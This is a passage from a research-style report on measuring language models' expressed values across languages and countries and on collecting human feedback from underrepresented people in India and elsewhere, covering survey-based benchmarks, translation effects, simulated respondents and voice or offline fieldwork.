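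The Collective Intelligence Project also argues that, without public input, a small share of the people affected will make the important decisions about AI. Even imperfect input can have some influence. After comparing public views with its Model Spec, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. This influence is a good reason to keep collecting such input, but it also makes the choice of participants more important, since 1,000 people can affect a product used by more than a billion.

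Cost is the hardest objection to assess because the builders publish pay rates but not full budgets. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for 1,500 people. Sending interviewers to villages in dozens of countries would cost far more. But Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so low pay is unlikely to be the main reason it attracted so few people with little schooling. Translating the instructions and hiring people to check explanations in Hindi or Portuguese would have removed the English requirement without sending interviewers to villages.

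## Value tests of language models in many languages

A developer who cannot pay for interviews in villages can still test a finished model against surveys that other organisations have conducted there. These tests often lead to claims that a model's values are closest to one country's, or that it is more conservative in one language than in another. The strength of these claims depends on the prompts, the scoring formula and the people who answered the survey.

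### From a survey question to a score

GlobalOpinionQA, an early dataset for these tests, illustrates the usual procedure. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. They put the questions to one Anthropic model and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. For each country, they calculated the share of respondents who had chosen each option. They then compared the two with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

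d = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the country's share, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all options. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A country's similarity score is the average of 1 − d over all questions.

Later studies follow broadly the same steps, usually starting by removing questions that make no sense for software. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. People and models therefore answer slightly different questions even before translation.

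Researchers also have several ways to turn a model's replies into a distribution. Durmus and colleagues read the probabilities directly, but these are unavailable for many commercial models. Others ask the same question dozens of times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a percentage for each option. Stated percentages are easy to collect, but they may be closer to a forecast of how people answer than to the opinion a user would get from the model.

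Similarity scores also depend on the formula used, so scores from different formulas are not comparable. In the earlier example about religion, people's answers split 60, 30 and 10 and the model's split 80, 15 and 5. The distance was 20 percentage points, which gives a similarity of 0.80. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.19, which gives 0.81. The Wasserstein distance, another common measure, takes account of the order of the options by measuring the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale. Here that is 0.25 steps out of a possible two, which gives 0.875.

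A model's score is hard to interpret without a human benchmark. Libovický scaled answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between countries. The United States and Britain differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Mistral, a small open model, differed from Americans by 0.022 when Libovický sampled many answers, each with its reasoning written out first, but by 0.188 when he took only the model's most likely reply. The model therefore looked either about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another or further from them than Germans are from Iranians, depending on a setting that many studies do not report.

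### What the multilingual comparisons found

Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose answers in English were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It had been trained mostly on English text and on ratings by North Americans. The team then used the model to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. Asking the questions in these languages did not bring the model's answers closer to the views of their speakers. Its answers in Russian were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

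Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that prompting models in a country's own language usually brought their answers closer to opinion there. They compared eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries on 144 questions. They tested the effect of language on ten countries that the survey had covered in a single language, using the survey's own translations. Switching from English to the local language raised the alignment score in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method.

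The gains were small, however. For China, the average score across models rose from 0.812 to 0.837. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.786 for Egypt, its worst match, to 0.897 for the United States, its best, a gap more than four times as large. These results could differ from the 2023 ones because of the better translations, newer models or different way of collecting answers. The test covered Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese, which all have plenty of text online, so the gains may not extend to Hausa or Nepali.

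Liu and colleagues also compared the models with a simple baseline, the average of all countries' answers, which matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales.

Prompting in local languages does not fully solve this problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions of how appropriate people find everyday behaviour with survey answers from 90 societies. The study repeated the test with local-language prompts for 16 of the societies, and every model still predicted smaller differences between them than the survey measured. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can be good at a language without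 representing the values of the people who speak it.

Language can also change how models compare. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. They asked each question four times in English, Spanish and French. Depending on the language and scale, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed order when the language changed from English. Some of those models had been almost tied, so some of the reversals were probably due to chance.

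The models nearly always stayed in the left-wing, libertarian part of the chart. The exception was GPT-3.5, an old model, which crossed to the authoritarian side when the questions were in French and moved from −5.7 to −0.9 on the economic scale. GPT-5.2 moved further left in French, from −5.7 to −7.4. Researchers therefore could not correct for the effect of French by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

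Other designs have produced different results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a test by Helwe and colleagues in 33 languages, in which changing the language moved models about two and a half times as far as assigning them a nationality. Weeber and colleagues, however, used 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party and found very few significant differences between five Western European languages. They had first excluded models that answered unreliably, which may explain part of the contrast.

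### Randomness or representation

The strongest criticism of these tests is that they may measure a question's format more than any value. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had models reply with an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

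Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed such preferences when they forced it to choose between people from two countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. A survey of villagers can produce similarly misleading results if it offers no "neither" option.

People's answers also change with how a question is asked, as the Nigerian phone experiment showed. When a thousand people answer, though, many individual errors cancel out. Reversing the options can shift all of one model's answers in the same direction, and asking the model a thousand times in the same format does not correct this.

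Later work partly supports the criticism. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions used to place countries on a map of cultural values. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread across models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so a single answer could not reliably distinguish the model in those cases from the others. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

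Despite the noise, the same study found that all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half, which is typical of Western countries, although some came from Chinese developers. A ratio above 1 is a problem mainly for single answers. If the effects of 30 wordings are independent, averaging over them makes the error about 5.5 times smaller (√30). Averaging doesn't help with tone, because a friendly instruction can shift every answer the same way.

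When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the overall ranking of countries stayed stable, and each model's new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or higher. This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' findings, because a format change can alter many individual answers and still leave a model's answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Egyptians. Broad statements about which countries a model resembles are therefore safer than claims about exact distances.

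*Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that some of the instability is appropriate, because culturally competent people respond differently in different situations and a competent model should too. It proposes a test that divides the shift caused by meaningful changes of context by the shift caused by trivial ones. If a model's advice on marriage moves 20 points when the person asking is a widow instead of a student, and 5 points when the options change order, the ratio is 4. A ratio near 1 would mean that the context mattered no more than the trivial changes. The test is sensible, but it does not justify large shifts in scores when only the order of the options has changed.

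Even a stable score may not predict how a model behaves. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who measured models' values in three ways and found that the results correlated only weakly with the models' behaviour in situations involving those values. A model could match Kenyan survey answers about family and still give a Kenyan user advice that most Kenyans would reject.

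### Translation, command of the language or a different value

Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time in English, and 65% in Hausa, that a chatbot should tell people to consult their family. The Hausa translation may be gentler, using a verb closer to "remind", as in the earlier example of unequal intercepts. The model may understand Hausa poorly and agree by default. Or it may understand both versions and express a different value in Hausa. A developer should correct the questionnaire in the first case, improve the model's Hausa in the second, and decide whether the difference is acceptable in the third.

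A second, independent translation is the most direct check on the first explanation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL, a machine translation service, to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French again. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the first translation. The team also reworded all three questionnaires by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score shifted from its score in English, with positive numbers indicating a shift to the right.

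| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, second translation | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, second translation | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

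The second translations produced similar shifts to the official ones, so faults in the official versions cannot explain most of the pattern. The reworded questionnaires produced larger changes. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and three models that had barely moved in Spanish now shifted left. The English questions had also changed, which may explain some of these differences. A different political questionnaire also produced shifts between languages, but not always for the same models. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that language affects models' answers, but the size of any one shift is unreliable.

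Poor command of the language probably does not explain the shifts in the newer models, since Spanish and French are among the best-represented languages online. It is a much more plausible explanation for languages with less text online. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scoring how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English makes up 41% of the archive, Spanish and French almost 5% each, Nepali about 0.05% and Fijian 0.0001%. The gap in quality between well-represented and poorly represented languages is smaller in newer models, but it remains.

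The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that even some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are underrepresented online, particularly those of poorer countries. Many of the people whom web panels miss speak such languages.

Machine translation makes the problem harder to diagnose. In a language with little text online, the translated questions are likely to be worse, and the model is also likely to understand them less well. If answers shift more in Nepali than in Spanish, researchers therefore cannot tell which error is responsible. Using the tested model as the translator, as Durmus and colleagues did, makes the errors even harder to separate, because the model may misunderstand the same word when translating a question and again when answering it. For these languages, people have to translate the questions or at least check them.

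*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) offers an easy way to check a model's command of a language. It found that translation quality usually predicted how well models did on other tasks. For one model, translation quality had a 0.94 correlation with reading comprehension across 115 languages. A researcher could first measure how well a model translates into Hausa, and give little weight to its Hausa value scores if the result is poor. A good result is less conclusive, because models that translated competently in M-GATE often did little better than guessing when asked whether a sentence was grammatical.

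Several checks together can narrow down the cause of a shift.

| Check | Translation is the cause | Weak command is the cause | A different expressed value is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second translation by another person | The shift changes or disappears | The shift usually remains | The shift remains |
| Also ask about the opposite statement | One of the two answers looks out of line | The model often agrees with both | The answers are opposite, as they should be |
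| Have the model explain the question in English | The explanation repeats the translator's mistake | The explanation is wrong, though speakers find the question clear | The explanation is correct |
| Give bilingual people one version at random | Their answers shift too | Their answers stay about the same | Their answers need not shift |

Another design varies the language and the country separately, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* did with four societies and four languages. For example, a researcher could ask a model to predict how Kenyans and Germans would answer, using both Swahili and German for each country. If Swahili moved the predictions for both countries the same way, it would have a general effect on the model's answers. If it brought only the Kenyan predictions closer to what Kenyans said, it would be helping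 the model use better information about Kenya.

A test with different questions in each language cannot separate these causes. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes X-Value, a test containing 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages. It tests whether models can recognise inappropriate values in a text, rather than which values they express. Two native speakers of each language labelled the answers, and a third settled disagreements. Given detailed instructions, ten leading models agreed with the labels 74% to 83% of the time.

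Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was about 85% in Arabic and Thai, 78% in English, 76% in Urdu and 75% in Vietnamese. English has far more text online than Thai, so the models' command of each language cannot be the main reason for the ranking. The questions came largely from websites popular with speakers of each language, so the Thai ones may have been easier. The labels also reflect very few people. Two or three native speakers who can do a long written task cannot represent how Urdu speakers in general judge a statement about religion or gender.

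Researchers can also avoid translation by having fluent speakers write the questions. *REALITYTEST* (2026) collected 3,152 messages in five languages from people trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI. When models were asked direct questions from this collection, language explained 1% to 3% of the variation in whether they said they were AI, while phrasing explained 26% in text and 37% in speech. The study covers honesty in one situation and in five major languages, but it suggests that researchers should test many phrasings in each language before attributing a difference in values to the language.

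### The people behind the reference distribution

All these tests treat the survey answers as the truth. Libovický notes that World Values Survey respondents usually answer an interviewer, who records each reply as a number. Most national teams conduct the interviews in person, though some richer countries have used web or postal forms. In-person interviews reach people whom web panels miss, but the answers are also subject to interviewer effects like those found in Benin.

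The survey's latest wave covers only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. According to Liu and colleagues, the survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. In India, only Hindi meets that threshold, although Bengali, Marathi and Telugu each have tens of millions of speakers there. National teams can add languages but don't have to. People who speak smaller languages, live in remote or dangerous areas or refuse to take part are the most likely to be missing. The sample may also be skewed by schooling, as Afrobarometer's in-person samples were.

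Other reference distributions are even narrower. The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies questioned mostly students, so a model could match its Nigerian or Indian figures well and still be far from the views of most adults in those countries. The researchers checked whether this mismatch explained the models' weak accuracy, but such a check cannot show how the missing adults would have answered.

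The survey mode can even change the direction of a model's apparent error. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 70% of the time, while 50% of people in a country agree when surveyed in person and 85% agree when surveyed by phone. The model agrees 20 points too often compared with the in-person survey and 15 points too rarely compared with the phone survey. A developer correcting the model would adjust it in opposite directions depending on the survey, even though people's opinions were the same. The 35-point difference is about as large as the rise in agreement by phone in the Nigerian experiment.

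Mixing survey modes can also change which country a model seems to resemble. Suppose that 40% of people in a second country would agree in person, but researchers interviewed them by phone and 75% agreed. The model would then appear to be 5 points from the second country and 20 from the first. With in-person interviews in both countries, it would be 30 points from the second and still 20 from the first. A value evaluation should therefore report the survey mode beside each country's score and avoid ranking countries that were surveyed in different modes against each other.

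Other obstacles to comparison would remain even with better fieldwork. The dispute over whether the World Values Survey measures the same attitudes everywhere applies to these tests too, because any difference in how people in a country understood a question affects the measured distance between their answers and the model's.

### Can models stand in for people no one has interviewed?

If a model can predict how a group would answer, a developer might be able to simulate the people a survey missed. The prompt describes a person, such as a 50-year-old farmer who never went to school, and the model answers as that person. Nguyen and Ahmad trace this idea to a study by Argyle and colleagues, who used such descriptions to reproduce answers from an American election survey. Simulated respondents cost almost nothing and are always available, so developers will be most tempted to use them where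 real interviews are expensive.

The coverage formula shows when simulated offline adults would help. In the invented country, 32% of adults are online, and 50% of them agreed about consulting the family, compared with 70% of offline adults. The web survey was therefore 13.6 points too low. If 58% of the simulated offline adults agree, combining their answers with the web answers gives 55.4%, which reduces the error to 8.2 points. But if the model's answers follow a stereotype of villagers and 95% agree, the estimate is 80.6%, which is 17 points too high and worse than using the web survey alone. Simulation helps here only if its figure is between 50% and 90%, and nobody can tell whether it is without interviewing offline adults.

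Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country risks stereotyping. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model assigned 0.8% probability to "morally unacceptable". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, that rose to 73.9%. In the surveys, about 31% of both Russians and Americans chose this option, so Americans matched Russians far more closely on this answer than the model did.

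Khan and colleagues found the same across 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Optimising the prompt on half of the questions and people's real answers to them reduced the ratio to 1.9. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Liu and colleagues raised the average score for China from 0.812 to 0.860 by telling models to answer as Chinese people and showing them Chinese respondents' real answers to five other questions. This method requires survey data from the group, which developers lack for people no one has interviewed.

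A simulated population also has to reproduce how opinions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life may also be more likely to think that mothers should stay at home. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that matching the answers to each question separately does not establish that a model represents a population. In Libovický's results, for instance, the Mistral setting that came closest to Americans' average answers differed from Americans by 1.62 on his measure of the links between answers, while pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95.

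Models can also misrepresent how much people agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, compared models with World Values Survey data from ten countries and found that the models often failed to reproduce a consensus or exaggerated it. For human feedback, an exaggerated consensus could hide disagreement that should lead a developer to offer more than one answer.

The evidence on less schooled or rural people is discouraging, but mostly indirect. Libovický cites a study by Qu and Wang in which ChatGPT simulated public opinion better for Western, English-speaking countries and showed biases by gender, ethnicity and social class. He also cites Kazemi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's error rates on societal values were more than five times as high for languages with few digital resources as for those with many. People without schooling in poor countries often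 belong to several of the groups that models simulate badly, but none of these results directly measures how well a model predicts the answers of villagers who never went to school.

The World Values Survey records respondents' schooling and whether they live in a town or a village. Researchers could use this existing data to have models predict the answers of unschooled rural respondents in Ethiopia or Bangladesh, and compare the errors with those for urban graduates. A good result would justify some confidence in the models' predictions for similar people whom interviewers had reached, but it would be weaker evidence about people who speak a language the survey did not use.

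A safer use of simulation is to combine it with real interviews. Suppose researchers interview 300 randomly chosen offline adults and also have a model predict their answers from their age, sex, schooling and district. The model then uses census records to predict answers for the whole offline population. The researchers correct the average of these predictions by the model's average error among the 300 people. If the correlation between predicted and actual answers is r, the best version of this method multiplies the margin of error by √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.3, the margin falls from 5.2 points to 4.9, about the same gain as from 30 more interviews.

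## Field trials that collect feedback by voice, in person or offline

Correcting a model's predictions with 300 interviews of offline adults still requires interviewers. To collect human feedback, they also have to get people to judge chatbot answers, which most interviewees have never done. Two projects in India have collected such judgments from people outside the usual web panels. Both recruited through Karya, an organisation that pays people in low-income communities to do data work on their phones.

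### Pariksha

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages, using about 90,000 human judgments. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on money and ten on local culture, such as why a Telugu woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. They wrote each set from scratch, whereas an earlier pilot used machine translations that native speakers checked. Writing from scratch avoids translation errors, but it means a model's scores in two languages come from different questions.

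Workers saw a question and two answers on a smartphone, without the models' names. They chose the first answer, the second or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs, and the majority choice determined the result. Each model's answers appeared first and second equally often, and a tenth of the pairs appeared again in reverse order. The remaining judgments, roughly 26,000, were ratings of single answers.

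The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess that uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B, leading models in 2024, ranked highest in most languages. The three judges of each pair agreed fairly well, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some pairs were probably easy to judge because the weakest models had no special training in Indian languages. People would probably agree less about whether a helper should send Amina to her family.

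The whole exercise took three weeks, according to Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input*, which weakens the argument that only web panels can keep up with new models. But the number of judgments makes the evidence look broader than it is, because in each language any two models were compared on only 20 different questions. If one model won 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. The overall rankings are more reliable because each model was compared with many others, but always on the same 20 questions.

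In a preliminary report on 29 models, Watts and colleagues described Karya's workers as a community representing the average Indian. Karya recruits in every state and concentrates on rural and marginalised communities, so its workers probably differ from the members of a web panel. But the workers had to read two answers of up to 300 words each on a smartphone, which excludes people who cannot read and makes the task hard for those who read slowly.

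### The three phases of Samiksha

Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project then built Samiksha, which gives local organisations a say in what to test. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a first pilot on health, which ran from June to August 2025.

In the first phase, researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They used the interviews to draw up a list of health topics and four criteria for a good answer. In the second phase, 15 paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and adapted another 780 from the logs of existing chatbots. The questions included whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but hospital doctors prevent it.

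In the third phase, 23 people judged answers from three models. They rated single answers, chose between pairs and recorded a voice note for each judgment. Twelve of them had also written questions.

The 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, and 14 had university-level education. Even if half of all Indian adults had that much education, a random sample of 15 would include 14 or more such people only about once in 2,000 draws. The pilot therefore shows that young, educated speakers of three languages can do the work, but it provides almost no evidence about people with little schooling. The writers' ages also limit what the questions cover. One topic was care for the elderly, but no elderly people wrote questions, so the dataset includes only the worries of people who look after their parents.

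The examples given to the workers also affected what they asked. A sample question about snake bites led several people to write about rat bites, and a sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit led to a question about papaya. A developer who wants to know what villagers would ask a chatbot should therefore collect some questions before showing any examples.

The interviews with organisations came close to a question of values. One representative said that if a woman's family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot should acknowledge her family situation rather than just tell her she is free to ignore them. This is nearly the choice in the story about Amina, but the opinion came from an organisation, and nobody asked a sample of women. Several representatives warned that they could not speak for users. They also disagreed about what answers should be like. One favoured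 reassuring answers even if they were slightly misleading, while another wanted complete and accurate answers with references.

### Eleven languages and two different rankings

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the expansion to ten Indian languages and Indian English. The team consulted 14 organisations about health, law, finance and education. Workers wrote 23,785 questions and made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 models. The paper describes the workers as native speakers and current or potential users of AI, but doesn't give their number, age, schooling or literacy, so readers can't tell whether the expansion reached beyond the kind of people in the pilot. The models' answers could run to 400 words, which suggests that the expansion still relied on confident readers.

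The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives somewhat different totals, with six subject areas instead of four. It also reports interest from Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka, where a small version has already run.

Human judges ranked GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, last of the 14 models when they scored answers one at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. AI judges ranked it first both ways. Much of the conflict between people and AI judges that Bhat and colleagues stress disappears when people choose between answers instead of scoring them.

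The scoring rule may explain part of the difference. For both content and language, workers ticked faults from a list. An answer with no faults scored 3, an answer with one fault scored 2, and an answer with two or more scored 1. GPT-5 tended to write long answers full of jargon, so its answers could have several faults and still be more useful than a rival's. Last place also means little because the 14 models' average scores lay within 0.25 points of each other.

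Workers marked both answers as bad in 23.8% of pairwise comparisons and both as good in only 0.6%. In Tamil, they marked both as bad in 39.3% of comparisons. Placement on the screen hardly mattered, with workers preferring the first answer 37.6% of the time and the second 38.1%. That result may not hold for listeners, who cannot look back at the first answer.

The models differed most in their knowledge of local circumstances. Some answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, recommending payment services that Indians don't use. In workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, health experts said a chatbot should not offer home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people may choose the remedy and put off the visit. Finance experts said many answers assumed access to a bank, although poor rural women often borrow informally. The workshops took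 place online and mostly in English.

Workers in Pariksha and Samiksha judged quality, trust and local fit, but nobody compared the results with a reference distribution, so neither measured values in the way a value evaluation does. Karya's Sanmati project is closer to the subject of values. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), 20,000 low-income women in eight states helped identify gender bias in six Indian languages, producing more than 15,000 sentences. Their judgments show what these women regard as biased, which depends partly on their values. But the project set out to build a test of bias, which doesn't estimate what share of women hold each view.

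### Comparing two answers by ear

Karya's workers already gave their reasons aloud. A version for people who cannot read would also need the question and answers as audio. An interviewer could play the question, then the two answers in random order, ask the listener to describe how the answers differ, and record the choice by keypress or voice. The table gives rough times for 60-word answers, assuming the reading speed used earlier.

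| Step | Memory load | Voice and accent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the question and both answers | High, because the listener must remember the first answer while hearing the second | Listeners may prefer a voice that sounds educated or local | 70 seconds |
| Ask for the difference in the listener's own words | Reveals what the listener has forgotten | An interviewer may prompt some people more than others | 30 seconds |
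| Take the choice, including "neither" | The listener must remember which key or word goes with which answer | None with keys; software may mishear a spoken choice | 10 seconds |
| Ask for a reason | Low | The recording may identify the speaker | 30 seconds |
| Later, repeat one pair in ten in reverse order | The listener may remember the earlier choice | The same recordings must play again | 140 seconds per repeat |

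Twenty pairs and two repeats would take about 50 minutes, not counting the time needed to explain what a chatbot is. Two answers at Samiksha's 400-word limit would take six minutes to hear, so a session with answers that long would cover far fewer pairs. Shortening long answers would save time, but people would then be judging the editor's work. It would be better to have the models write for listeners from the start. Samiksha's health experts liked bullet points, for example, but these lose most of their use when read aloud.

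The same speaker should record both answers in a pair. If a man reads the blunt answer and a woman the tactful one, listeners may be choosing between the speakers rather than the answers. The team should assign pairs at random to several speakers so that it can measure how much the voice affects listeners' choices.

Reversing the order of the answers when a question is repeated helps researchers separate guessing from a habit of choosing the last answer heard. Suppose 75% of people choose the same answer both times, 20% choose the later-heard answer both times and 5% choose the earlier-heard answer both times. A guesser has a one-in-four chance of choosing the earlier-heard answer twice, so if only guessers do this, 20% of people are guessing. Guessers also make up 5 points of the later-heard group, which leaves 15% who follow the order, and 10 points of the 75% who looked consistent, which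 leaves 65% with a stable preference.

Spoken reasons are useful, but workers in Samiksha's pilot, who had to explain each of four ratings aloud, found this difficult and slow. The expansion kept the spoken explanation only for the question about local knowledge. People new to the task may find it even harder, so an interviewer could ask for a reason on only a random fifth of the pairs.

### Software that listens and asks

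An AI voice interviewer converts the respondent's speech to text, generates a reply with a language model, and speaks it in a synthetic voice. It can answer questions and detect misunderstandings, which a recorded survey can't do, while holding many more conversations at once than a human interviewer could. In the Burkina Faso experiment, far fewer women finished a recorded phone survey than one with a live interviewer. An AI interviewer would be useful if it kept most of the human interviewer's completion rate at a cost closer to that of a recording. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a recording, a human interviewer or an AI interviewer, and reporting completion rates by sex, schooling and language.

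Speech recognition is a likely source of failure. In ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), the language organisation CLEAR Global says that training recordings often come from young urban men. Systems trained on them may fail rural women, speakers of regional variants and people who mix two languages in a sentence. The article gives no error rates by language. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) quotes a speaker at a conference in Accra who compared the roughly 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper, a speech recognition system, with the 16 hours available to a local project.

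Errors can create differences between groups that do not exist. Suppose 70% of both men and women prefer the first of two answers, but the software swaps "first" and "second" for 5% of men and 20% of women. If p is the true share and e the error rate, the recorded share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

This gives 68% for men and 62% for women, a false gap of 6 points. A developer should therefore measure errors in each group before fieldwork. With 200 recorded choices per group and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 points, small enough to reveal a serious problem.

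Using one synthetic voice for every interview removes differences between interviewers, but the voice can still influence answers. If respondents agree more readily with that voice, the error is the same in every interview and can't be detected from the data. Assigning several voices at random would at least show whether the voice affects answers. People who have just had a pleasant conversation with a machine may also be reluctant to tell it that machines give bad advice, so a person should conduct at least some of the interviews about AI.

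### Collecting choices without a connection

A team can collect feedback in places without a signal by generating a chatbot's answers in advance and sending an interviewer with recordings of them on a tablet. Widely used survey tools such as ODK already save completed forms until the device reconnects. Respondents can't ask follow-up questions, though, so they judge single answers instead of conversations.

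*Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) proposes adding speech recognition that also works offline. Local speakers record each permitted answer about five to ten times. The software turns the recordings into lists of numbers and averages them. It then compares a respondent's answer with these averages and accepts the closest match if it is close enough. Otherwise, it rejects the answer and the form can ask again. Fendji estimates that the program would take up less than a quarter of a megabyte, so it could run on cheap phones.

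The method is unusually well suited to pairwise choices, which need only a few words, such as "first", "second", "neither" and "again". It would work poorly for open questions or large numbers. It can return only words that someone has recorded, though it can still pick the wrong one. A stricter matching threshold lets in fewer wrong matches but makes more people repeat themselves. For feedback, the stricter setting is usually safer, since a wrong match is indistinguishable from a real preference. But if older women have to repeat every answer, more of them will give up. Fendji presents a design and has not yet measured its accuracy in the field.

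### Discussion before the answer

All these methods collect people's judgments soon after they first encounter a chatbot. A deliberative poll gives them more time to think. Organisers survey a random sample, then bring the participants together to learn about the issue, discuss it in moderated small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. Polls in Ghana and Uganda have included people who could not read, which is possible when organisers present the material aloud or on video and interviewers read out the questions. Those polls dealt with local policy problems, not AI.

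The closest AI example that Bhat and colleagues cite is STELA, in which underrepresented communities in the United States discussed what rules a chatbot should follow. In a version in rural Ghana, people could hear a chatbot's answers to questions like their own, then the arguments for and against sending Amina to her family. Their answers afterward would probably be better informed than their first reactions.

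Answers given after the meeting would also no longer describe what the public thinks, because most of the public has not had the discussion. The answers from before the meeting are the right ones for a reference distribution. The later answers are more useful for deciding what a model should be allowed to do.

Group discussion can introduce errors of its own. An educated man may dominate, or people may settle on a compromise, as they did when IDinsight had groups divide a budget. Separate groups for women and a private final vote with coloured tokens would help. People in a group also influence each other, which reduces precision, as sharing an interviewer does. If 240 people meet in groups of 12 and a tenth of the variation in their answers is due to the group, the result is about as precise as 114 independent answers.

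### Pay, privacy and the organisations in between

How a project pays people affects whose preferences count. Karya reports 134,565 workers, 58% of them women, and $3.2 million in wages since it began, an average of about $24 each. The workers it profiles earned between $333 and $1,500, so some people do far more work than others. If ten busy workers judge 100 pairs each and 100 others judge five each, the ten supply two-thirds of the feedback. A project can prevent this by limiting the number of judgments per person, or by giving each person the same total weight.

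Paying per task also penalises people who listen instead of reading. Samiksha's pilot paid 20 rupees per evaluation. At that rate, someone who spends six minutes listening to a pair of answers can earn at most 200 rupees an hour, while someone who reads the pair in three minutes can earn up to 400. Paying for time would remove the incentive to choose before the second answer has finished playing.

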